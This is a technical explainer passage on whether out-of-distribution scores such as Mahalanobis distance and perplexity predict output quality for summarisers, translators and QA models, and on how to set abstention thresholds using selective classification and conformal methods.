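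If the premises hold, the conclusion mostly follows, but only for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar texts. It doesn't imply that the score can identify bad summaries of articles from a single newspaper, or that a more accurate detector makes a better filter. Ren and colleagues measured output quality as well as OOD scores, so their data can be used to test each step.

### How much quality falls

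For summarisation, three crowd workers rated each of 100 summaries from each of four datasets on whether it was informative, fluent and faithful to the text. The table gives the median rating, averaged over texts, on a scale from 0.2 to 1. It also gives ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference summary.

| Dataset | Human rating | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.698 | 0.474 |
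| CNN/DailyMail | 0.624 | 0.226 |
| Reddit TIFU | 0.450 | 0.140 |
| SAMSum | 0.376 | 0.210 |

Summary quality falls as the texts become less familiar, from an average of about 3.5 out of 5 for BBC articles to 1.9 for chats. But summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles still average 3.1, only 0.37 points below those of BBC articles. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of this difference is about 0.14 points, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. A filter that rejected every CNN article would discard summaries that are, on average, almost as good as those it kept.

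The results would have looked different under ROUGE-1, because the scores on CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum are close. The BBC-trained model writes one-sentence summaries, while the CNN/DailyMail references have several sentences, so even a good summary misses many of the reference's words.

Ren and colleagues scored translations with BLEURT, a learned measure from 0 to 1 that compares a translation with a human one. The last column gives the share of each test set's distinct word sequences that also occur in the training data, as a geometric mean over sequences of one to four words.

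| Test set | BLEURT | BLEU | Overlap with training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 | 53.8 | 7.7% |
| Newstest2014 | 0.731 | 39.8 | 4.9% |
| Held-out in-domain text | 0.674 | 41.8 | 8.3% |
| News discussions (test set) | 0.671 | 37.9 | 4.6% |
| News discussions (development set) | 0.664 | 30.9 | 5.1% |
| Medical | 0.643 | 34.2 | 4.3% |
| IT | 0.588 | 28.3 | 4.0% |
| MTNT | 0.565 | 32.0 | 2.5% |
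| Subtitles | 0.552 | 22.8 | 2.8% |
| Koran | 0.491 | 12.9 | 2.8% |

The legal texts are OOD by dataset label, yet they have the best translations by both measures. Their overlap with the training data may explain this. The training data contains 1.1% of their distinct four-word sequences, close to the 1.3% for held-out text and at least twice the share for any other OOD set. Legal writing repeats fixed phrases, and a model that has learned the French equivalent of a phrase can reuse it. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, since the held-out text overlaps slightly more and gets worse translations. Formulaic sentences may also be easier to translate.

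Overlap predicts quality well across the ten test sets. In 38 of the 44 pairs that differ in overlap, the set with more overlap has the higher BLEURT score. The dataset label predicts quality less well because it groups the legal texts with the Koran.

The input RMD fails to detect legal sentences as out-of-distribution, with an AUROC of 0.389, but this failure helps with abstention because a filter that treats these sentences as familiar keeps the best translations. The input RMD detects newstest2014 sentences fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.798, but their translations have a higher BLEURT score than those of the held-out text, so a filter that rejects them removes better-than-average translations.

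### Ranking datasets and ranking texts

To find out how well each score predicts quality, Ren and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two rankings pair by pair. For $n$ texts without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs agree. Ren and colleagues reverse the sign of the OOD scores and perplexity, so a positive tau always means that a text with a worse score tends to have a worse output.

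An OOD score can have a high tau over several datasets combined even if it doesn't predict quality within any of them. Suppose four news articles have OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their summaries have quality ratings of 7, 9, 6 and 8. Four chats have scores of 11, 12, 13 and 14, and their summaries have ratings of 3, 5, 2 and 4. Within each group, the text with the higher score has the lower quality in three of the six pairs and the higher quality in the other three, so tau is 0. But in all 16 pairs of an article and a chat, the chat has the higher score and the lower quality. Over all eight texts, the higher score therefore goes with the lower quality in 22 of 28 pairs, which gives a tau of 0.57.

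Rejecting the four chats raises the average quality from 5.5 to 7.5. After that, the score is no longer useful. Rejecting the article with the highest remaining score removes a summary of quality 8 and lowers the average to 7.3.

The summarisation results are similar for input embeddings. The table gives the correlation (tau) with the human ratings, within each dataset and over all 400 texts. The consistency model estimates whether the article supports the summary.

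| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD, input | 0.044 | −0.018 | −0.017 | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| RMD, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Binary logits, input | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| MD, output | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| RMD, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Binary logits, output | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
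| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Consistency model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

These values are imprecise because each dataset has only 100 texts. For two unrelated rankings of 100 texts without ties, tau falls between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of samples. The input scores therefore show no clear relation to quality within any dataset, though SAMSum is borderline.

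The input RMD reaches a tau of 0.336 over all texts because it ranks the datasets in roughly the right order. About three quarters of the 79,800 pairs combine texts from different datasets. If we ignore ties, which are common because the ratings are coarse, the tau over all texts is about a quarter of the average tau within datasets plus three quarters of the tau for pairs from different datasets. Pairs within the same dataset contribute only about 0.008 of the input RMD's 0.336.

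The same calculation for the output RMD gives about 0.047 out of 0.385. On mixed pairs, the two scores do almost equally well, with taus of about 0.44 and 0.45. The output RMD's advantage comes mostly from ranking summaries within the three shifted datasets, where its tau ranges from 0.177 to 0.314.

The output RMD may partly measure how odd the output is rather than how unfamiliar the input is, which would make it more useful for abstention. It can separate a copyright notice from a good summary of a similar CNN article. Within XSum, where failures like the copyright notice are probably rarer, its tau is only 0.053.

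Perplexity has the opposite pattern. Its tau is 0.256 within XSum and only 0.068 within SAMSum. This difference is barely larger than chance could produce in samples of this size, but the decline across all four datasets makes it more credible. Ren and colleagues also grouped texts by output RMD instead of by dataset and found that perplexity predicted quality less well as the RMD rose.

### The same test for translation

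In translation, perplexity is the better guide to output quality within individual datasets. The table gives the tau correlation with BLEURT. COMET is the model used in the detection experiments to judge translations without a reference.

| Test set | Perplexity | COMET | MD, input | RMD, input | RMD, output | Binary logits, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out in-domain text | 0.309 | 0.184 | −0.081 | 0.147 | 0.086 | 0.144 |
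| Newstest2014 | 0.337 | 0.397 | −0.131 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.116 |
| News discussions (development set) | 0.352 | 0.402 | −0.129 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.141 |
| News discussions (test set) | 0.375 | 0.443 | −0.117 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.162 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.324 | −0.171 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.124 |
| Medical | 0.224 | 0.253 | 0.041 | 0.013 | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| Koran | 0.222 | 0.359 | −0.147 | −0.071 | −0.077 | 0.025 |
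| IT | 0.225 | 0.174 | −0.093 | −0.060 | −0.056 | −0.071 |
| Subtitles | 0.227 | 0.297 | 0.012 | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| MTNT | 0.341 | 0.414 | −0.117 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.161 |
| All | 0.286 | 0.336 | 0.007 | 0.195 | 0.170 | 0.202 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that perplexity also predicts quality less well in translation as the data shift, though the decline is less severe. The table only partly supports this. Perplexity predicts quality less well on the medical, Koran, IT and subtitle texts than on the held-out text, but better on the other five OOD sets, including the noisy Reddit comments of MTNT.

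The plain input MD has a tau of 0.007 over all the sentences, although it detects subtitles with an AUROC of 0.900. Within most test sets, sentences further from the training data get slightly better translations. This may be because short sentences tend to lie further from the mean and are often easier to translate. The input RMD, which cancels some of this effect, has a positive tau on eight of the ten sets, but it is usually small.

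### When the better detector is the worse filter

On the summarisation data, the input binary-logit score is the best detector of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.997. But over all texts it correlates less with quality (tau of 0.233) than the input RMD (0.336) or the plain input MD (0.328) does, even though the plain MD's AUROC on those articles is only 0.651.

A calculation with the average ratings shows how this can happen. It assumes that a system receives equal numbers of texts from the four rated datasets and rejects half of them. A score that separates BBC articles perfectly from everything else, but orders the other texts at random, keeps all the BBC articles and a third of the rest, which gives an average rating of 0.59. A score that separates news from chats and stories, but doesn't separate CNN from BBC articles at all, has an AUROC of 0.5 on CNN/DailyMail. It keeps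 both news collections, however, and the average rating is 0.66.

The binary logits resemble the first of these scores, since their values for near and far shifts largely overlap. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Several detectors, including the MD, separated familiar from unfamiliar images well but gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of unfamiliar images. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a score can distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones.

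The consistency model and COMET, which are designed to judge outputs, predict quality well but are poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Of the scores in the two tables, the consistency model has the highest tau within CNN/DailyMail, at 0.308, and COMET has the highest over all the translations.

The binary logits may be at a disadvantage only in summarisation. In translation, the input binary-logit score has a tau of 0.202 over all sentences, slightly above the input RMD's 0.195.

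### Inputs outside a model's scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the distinction between unfamiliar and badly answered inputs a formal definition. If $f$ is a model and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, the scope of the model is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. Unlike OOD status, which depends only on the data, scope also depends on the model, so retraining can change whether an input is in scope. Summaries are rarely simply right or wrong, so applying the definition to them requires a threshold for acceptable quality.

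A model may answer an OOD input well, as the summary of the headlights story showed. It may also fail on an in-domain input, which even a perfect OOD detector would accept. Guérin and colleagues consider such failures especially dangerous in safety-critical systems because the detector does not filter them out.

A classifier can still answer correctly on shifted inputs. Brightening CIFAR-10 photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4 lowers one classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. It is unclear at which factor the images become out-of-distribution. A filter that rejected every image at a factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for each error.

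An OOD input guarantees an error in one case, when the correct answer is not among the labels a classifier can give. For example, a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" must be wrong about a frog. Much of the OOD research on image classifiers concerns such new classes, where the classifier should abstain on every OOD input. A text generator has no fixed list of answers, so no kind of input article guarantees a poor output.

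Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors with two network designs on 27 OOD image datasets. They report that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety and that comparing detectors on OOD data doesn't show which one best detects errors. They also got better detectors by fitting them without the misclassified training images. The equivalent for a summariser would be to fit the in-domain Gaussian only to articles that the model summarises well.

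### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ren and colleagues suggest that perplexity and distance make different errors because they estimate different kinds of uncertainty. Following work on classifiers, they treat perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when an article has many equally good summaries. They treat distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, as when a model that has only learned to summarise news is given a chat.

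If this is right, perplexity should predict quality best on familiar data, and distance should become more useful as the data shift. The summarisation results fit this pattern for the output RMD, whose tau rises from 0.053 on XSum to 0.314 on SAMSum while perplexity's tau falls. The translation results do not fit it, since perplexity has a tau of about 0.22 on the Koran and IT texts, while both RMDs have slightly negative ones.

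Another objection is conceptual. Perplexity comes from a single model's probabilities, which can spread out because the input is ambiguous or because the model has learned too little. In the translation rerun by Hofmann and colleagues, perplexity detected IT texts with an AUROC of 0.913. Ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain such a clear separation.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the model's inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that adding a feature to the data can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. For example, an English sentence containing "you" may not reveal whether the French translation needs "tu" or "vous". More training on isolated sentences cannot resolve this, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If the model also receives the preceding sentences, it may be able to learn which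 one to use.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) consider the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty too crude for machine learning. Researchers have used "epistemic" for quantities based on density, information and variance, which need not agree. Bickford Smith and colleagues also call it misleading to suggest that only epistemic uncertainty increases as inputs get farther from the training data.

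Their alternative starts from a decision. Let $p(z)$ be the model's beliefs about an unknown $z$, and let $\ell(a, z)$ be the loss from taking action $a$. The uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action $a^*$ under those beliefs:

$$h[p] = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(a^*, z)]$$

The lowest achievable expected loss is the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the loss is the negative log-probability of the true outcome. For a summariser that may abstain, the relevant loss would be the harm from showing a poor summary. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) doesn't include this loss. It measures where an embedding lies, so any link to quality has to come from data such as the ratings. Perplexity and the MD can still be useful together, because two scores can complement each other even if neither measures a pure kind of uncertainty.

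### Do the detectors measure unfamiliarity at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many detectors are unsuitable even for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extends their conference paper *Position* and mainly criticizes methods that use a classifier trained only on in-domain classes. A distance score measures how unusual an input's features are, and a confidence score measures how sure the model is of its label. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

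In one experiment, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the embeddings of the two animals overlapped almost completely.

They distinguish this problem from that of irrelevant features. With larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, they used the OOD images to choose how many of the main directions of variation to include in the MD. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset were often bad for another, so choosing them reliably requires knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive.

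For the summariser, irrelevant features seem to be a bigger problem than missing ones. The binary-logit score detects CNN and Daily Mail articles almost perfectly from the same input embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain the information that distinguishes these articles, but the MD doesn't give it enough weight. Li and colleagues object that the RMD for classifiers can't solve this problem because it uses only in-domain data. The objection only partly applies to the version for language models, because its background data comes from the web.

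Background data also have limits, because they can't cover every kind of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice. A web crawl is much broader but has the same limit.

Confidence scores did badly on text as well. Li and colleagues used BART, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, MultiNLI. When confidence scores were used to detect pairs from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task, the FPR95 was above 95%, no better than guessing. This failure at detection may be harmless for abstention, because BART could still label many of the accepted pairs correctly.

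They also reject epistemic uncertainty as a solution. As in-domain data accumulate, a model's uncertainty about its parameters shrinks towards zero, yet OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment with three image classes, more training data made detection worse. For the Mahalanobis distance, however, more data only make the estimates of the mean and covariance more precise. This is another reason to doubt that distance and epistemic uncertainty are the same.

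Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a shift or cope with it. For detection, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Even a perfect estimate would not be enough to decide when a model should abstain, because that also depends on how good its output is likely to be.

The responses so far have mostly added to the critique. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which describes its findings as complementary to the critique, reports that one image benchmark had placed a class from the training data in the OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some apparent detector failures may be errors in the test. On another new benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), every supervised model tested accepted most OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain images, even with the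 model's best detector.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for such failures. It claims to prove that, under idealised training that keeps only what the labels require, a classifier trained on a single domain, such as medical images, loses all information about the domain. XSum is also a single domain, but the binary-logit score works there, which shows that the summariser's embeddings still contain this information. One reason may be that PEGASUS was trained on other text before XSum.

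## From a score to a decision to abstain

A score only ranks texts. To decide whether to show a particular summary, a system also needs a threshold, and choosing one means weighing bad outputs shown against good ones withheld. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could refuse to name a poorly printed one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and $t$ for a refusal, with $t$ between 0 and 1. If the machine's best guess is right with probability $p$, the average penalty for answering is $1-p$, so the machine should refuse whenever $1-p > t$. With a refusal penalty of 0.2, it answers only when it is at least 80% sure.

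For any given error rate, this rule refuses as few characters as possible. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, adds that the error rate can be calculated from the refusals alone, without checking which answers were wrong. Suppose lowering $t$ from 0.30 to 0.29 makes the machine refuse another 1% of all characters. Its guesses for these characters would have been wrong about 30% of the time, so the error rate over all characters falls by about 0.3 percentage points.

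*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Unfamiliar inputs cause the same problem, because a model's confidence can be about right for one kind of text and far too high for another.

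### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where few people could say how many needless handovers are as bad as one crash. They therefore describe a system by how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. A selective classifier consists of a classifier $f$ and a selection function $g$, which is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Its coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are

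$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 10%. Raising the threshold on confidence lowers the coverage and, if the score is any good, the risk as well. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

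A summary can be poor, passable or good, so Ren and colleagues plot average quality instead of error. Let $q_i$ be the quality of output $i$, and let $K(\alpha)$ be the set of texts that remain after removing the share $\alpha$ with the worst scores. The quality-abstention curve is

$$Q(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|K(\alpha)|} \sum_{i \in K(\alpha)} q_i$$

The curve of $Q(\alpha)$ against the abstention rate $\alpha$ is the risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed, because coverage is $1-\alpha$ and, if the loss is $1-q_i$, selective risk is $1-Q(\alpha)$. Abstaining according to a good score removes the worst outputs first, so the curve rises early.

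### Combining perplexity with distance

Perplexity and RMD make different mistakes, as their correlations with quality within and across datasets suggest, so Ren and colleagues combine them in two ways. One is a sum of percentile ranks. If $R(x)$ is the position of text $x$ in a list of $N$ texts sorted by a score, its percentile rank is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \frac{R(x)}{N} \times 100$$

and the combined score is the percentile rank for perplexity plus the one for RMD. Their other method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. They train it on a random 10% of the data, with ROUGE-1 as the quality measure for summaries and BLEURT for translations.

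The example below uses invented numbers for six documents, with quality scored from 0 to 1 and ranks in brackets. Document D is a CNN article for which the model confidently wrote a copyright notice.

| Document | Quality | Perplexity | RMD | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, BBC article | 0.9 | 1.3 (1) | −50 (2) | 3 |
| B, BBC article | 0.5 | 2.2 (5) | −60 (1) | 6 |
| C, CNN article | 0.8 | 1.4 (2) | −10 (3) | 5 |
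| D, CNN article | 0.2 | 1.5 (3) | 120 (6) | 9 |
| E, chat | 0.4 | 1.9 (4) | 70 (4) | 8 |
| F, chat | 0.3 | 2.6 (6) | 90 (5) | 11 |

The RMDs differ by tens and the perplexities by tenths, so adding the raw values would order the documents the same way as RMD alone. Converting both to ranks puts them on the same scale. The next table gives the average quality of the documents kept, with the document just removed in brackets.

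| Documents removed | By perplexity | By RMD | By sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.56 (F) | 0.58 (D) | 0.56 (F) |
| 2 | 0.58 (B) | 0.65 (F) | 0.65 (D) |
| 3 | 0.63 (E) | 0.73 (E) | 0.73 (E) |
| 4 | 0.85 (D) | 0.70 (C) | 0.85 (B) |
| 5 | 0.90 (C) | 0.50 (A) | 0.90 (C) |

Rejecting documents by perplexity removes the copyright notice only on the fourth removal. Rejecting by RMD removes it first, but after the third removal only acceptable summaries remain, and the two best of them are then discarded. Using the sum avoids both mistakes, although RMD alone is slightly better if the system may reject only one document.

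### Results of the combined scores

The table gives Kendall's tau over all texts and the area under the quality-abstention curve. Quality is measured by human ratings for summarisation and by BLEURT for translation.

| Score | Tau, summarisation | Area, summarisation | Tau, translation | Area, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.300 | 0.458 | 0.286 | 0.627 |
| RMD, input | 0.336 | 0.466 | 0.195 | 0.623 |
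| RMD, output | 0.385 | 0.474 | 0.170 | 0.618 |
| Consistency model | 0.381 | 0.469 | | |
| COMET | | | 0.336 | 0.644 |
| Percentile sum, perplexity and input RMD | 0.358 | 0.468 | 0.361 | 0.647 |
| Percentile sum, perplexity and output RMD | 0.415 | 0.478 | 0.356 | 0.646 |
| Linear regression | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.352 | 0.645 |

The best combination beats every single score on both tasks. In translation it even edges past COMET, at almost no extra cost.

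The areas in the table are comparable only within a column, because they probably cover only part of the range of abstention rates, perhaps up to about 0.8. If they covered the full range from 0 to 1, a score unrelated to quality would have an area equal to the average quality of the pool, since abstaining by that score would not change the average. That average is 0.537 for the four rated summarisation datasets, and every summarisation area in the table is lower, even though all these scores have a clearly positive tau. If the range does end near 0.8, the gap of 0.023 between perplexity and the regression corresponds to about 0.14 points on the raters' five-point scale, averaged over abstention rates.

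The summarisation lead is also uncertain, because only 400 summaries were rated. For unrelated rankings of that length, tau has a standard error of about 0.03, which is as large as the percentile sum's lead over the output RMD. Comparing scores on the same texts reduces the error somewhat. The combinations also do better when ROUGE-1 replaces the human ratings, with areas of 0.228 and 0.229 against 0.221 for both perplexity and output RMD. In translation, with 1,000 sentences from each of ten test sets, the rise from 0.286 to 0.361 is far too large to be due to chance.

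That rise comes entirely from better ordering of sentences from different datasets. Within single test sets, the average tau is 0.300 for perplexity and 0.299 for its percentile sum with the input RMD. The combination is better on some sets and worse on others, including the Koran and IT texts. In summarisation, the combination also helps within datasets, where the average tau is 0.251 for the sum with output RMD, against 0.148 for perplexity and 0.190 for output RMD alone.

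The weights also matter. Adding both RMDs to perplexity gives distance two thirds of the weight, which lowers tau in translation from about 0.36 to 0.311.

### What the filter removes first

Ren and colleagues also counted how many texts from each dataset remain as the abstention rate rises. In summarisation, with the percentile sum as the score, the Reddit stories and SAMSum chats are rejected first. Few CNN or BBC articles are rejected until the abstention rate passes 30%, and the BBC articles remain longest. In translation, the Koran, the Reddit comments and the subtitles are rejected first, and the legal texts and held-out in-domain sentences last. In both tasks, the datasets are rejected roughly in order of average quality, lowest first.

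The rankings of individual CNN/DailyMail examples also look sensible. The three summaries that the combined score ranks worst are the two copyright notices for the creek and crisp stories and "It's all change in the world of Poldark", a summary of an article about a television drama that the raters gave 0.4. Among the best-ranked is a summary about a football manager's transfer plans, which the raters gave 0.8. The model copied it word for word from the article, so the combined score may partly favor copied text. Copying is safe and the model does it confidently, but XSum summaries aren't meant to be copied from the article.

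In translation, filtering by perplexity keeps better outputs than filtering by RMD until the abstention rate reaches about 65%, after which RMD does better. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that RMD is better at rejecting far shifts and perplexity at rejecting near ones. But a filter based on RMD rejects the far shifts first, so an advantage on them should appear at low abstention rates. A simpler explanation is that the legal texts, which have good translations and low RMDs, make up a growing share of what RMD keeps as the filter gets stricter. Repeating the comparison without the legal texts would show whether the crossover depends on them.

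### How much the test design helps

The regression is trained on labelled outputs for the same datasets that it is later tested on, but a real system would rarely have reference summaries for an unexpected kind of text. The labels give the regression only a small advantage, since the percentile sum does about as well without them. However, the percentile sum requires a choice between input and output RMD, and in summarisation the wrong choice lowers tau from 0.415 to 0.358.

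Computing a percentile rank requires a pool of other texts. In the experiments, the pool is the test set, but a deployed system receives texts one at a time and has to compare each with a stored pool. The contents of that pool can change which of two texts looks worse. Suppose text P has the higher perplexity, text Q has the higher RMD, and both RMDs exceed those of all BBC articles. In a pool of BBC articles, both texts get an RMD percentile of 100, so P looks worse because its perplexity is higher. In a pool that is half chats, P might have percentiles of 70 for perplexity and 50 for RMD, while Q might have 50 and 90. The percentiles then add up to 120 for P and 140 for Q, so Q looks worse.

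The gain from abstaining also depends on the mix of datasets. In the rated summarisation pool, with equal numbers from each dataset, rejecting all the Reddit stories and chats raises average quality from 0.54 to 0.66. If 97% of the texts were BBC articles and each of the other three datasets made up 1%, the same filter would raise the average only from 0.692 to 0.697. Any large gain would then have to come mostly from telling good BBC summaries from bad ones, which RMD hardly does.

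### Question answering under domain shift

A test is more demanding when the filter had no examples of the shift. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran such a test in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, using BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers by selecting a span of the passage. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as NewsQA (news articles) and TriviaQA (trivia questions with web text). The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18 to 48% of those in the other datasets.

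The simplest filter uses the probability that the model gives its chosen answer. This probability is lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but it drops less than accuracy does. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were correct on SQuAD, the familiar dataset, and 45% on the others. A single threshold therefore accepts too many unfamiliar questions and rejects too many familiar ones.

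Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer is correct. It is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven features: the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and a second dataset, and the test used a third. They averaged the results over all 20 pairs of second and third datasets. They also trained an outlier detector on the same features and data to predict whether a question came from SQuAD.

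| Filter | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The outlier detector and the best calibrator differ only in what they learned to predict, but at 80% accuracy the system can answer about 50% more questions with the calibrator. Even a detector that separated the datasets perfectly would have lower coverage than the calibrator at that accuracy. It would accept all the SQuAD questions and a few others chosen at random, for a coverage of about 51%. It couldn't reach 90% accuracy, because it wouldn't separate correct SQuAD answers from incorrect ones.

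Information about the domain still helps when combined with confidence. The calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy falls from 56.1% to 51.7% without passage length, which differs greatly between the datasets, and to 24.6% without the answer probabilities. Like the sum of perplexity and RMD, the calibrator works best with both kinds of information, and it learns from data how much weight to give each.

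The calibrator transfers better when the two unfamiliar datasets are more similar. It transfers best between TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets. Training it on any other dataset helps little with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The calibrator's advantage over the plain answer probability is largest when the test questions come from a mixture of sources, and it nearly disappears when they all come from one.

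With the calibrator, 80% of the system's answers are correct overall, but the figure is 89% for SQuAD questions and only 60% for unfamiliar ones. Someone who mostly asks unfamiliar questions would see about twice the error rate the operator aimed for.

### Setting the threshold

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to handle the trade-off between risk and coverage. An operator can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, as a newspaper that must not publish false summaries would do. The alternative is to fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk, which would suit a company whose staff can check only 10% of incoming texts by hand.

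However good the score, a strict risk target forces a minimum amount of abstention. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Let $\mu$ be the average loss if the system answered everything, $\alpha^*$ the target for the answers it gives, and 1 the largest possible loss. If the system answers a share $\phi$ of the inputs, the answered part contributes at most $\alpha^*\phi$ to $\mu$ and the unanswered part at most $1-\phi$. So $\mu \le \alpha^*\phi + 1 - \phi$, and rearranging gives

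$$1-\phi \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha^*}{1-\alpha^*}$$

BERT gets about 40% of the mixed questions wrong. To lower the error rate to 20% among the questions it answers, it must abstain on at least 0.2/0.8, or 25%, of all the questions. This matches the best possible coverage of 74.9% that Kamath and colleagues report. Higher coverage at this error rate would require better answers from the model.

Reaching the target on a sample doesn't guarantee reaching it in use, because the sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this with an exact bound. If $k$ of $m$ accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound $b$ on the true risk is the solution of

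$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer errors if the true risk were $b$, and $\delta$ is the chance we accept that the bound is wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$ and no errors in 100 answers, $b$ is 3%. With 5 errors in 100, it is about 10%.

Their algorithm sorts the labelled examples by confidence and searches for the lowest threshold whose error bound stays below the target. Each threshold it tries could meet the target by chance, so the algorithm divides $\delta$ by the number of search steps. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 labelled images, $\delta = 0.001$ and a target of 1% error, the network answered on 78.6% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. Without abstention, the same network was wrong on about 6.5% of images.

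Applying this to summaries requires defining an error, such as a rating below 3, and having people rate enough summaries. The 100 rated summaries per dataset in the study by Ren and colleagues would give only loose bounds.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) shows that whether a bound meets its target can depend heavily on the sample. His filters had to keep five language models from answering more than 15% of a set of questions that rest on a false assumption. He fixed each threshold on one part of the data, computed the bound on another, and repeated this with 100 random splits per model. With a few hundred questions, the bound met the target in only 45 to 55 of the 100 splits. When it did, the filter exceeded 15% on a third part of the data in at most 3.8% of cases, within the 5% that he had allowed.

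### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction methods give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. They assume only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Suppose we know the RMDs of 99 BBC articles, and a new BBC article arrives. If all 100 articles are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new article's RMD is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99 is therefore exactly 5%. A filter with its threshold there wrongly rejects 5% of BBC articles, even if the Gaussian fits badly.

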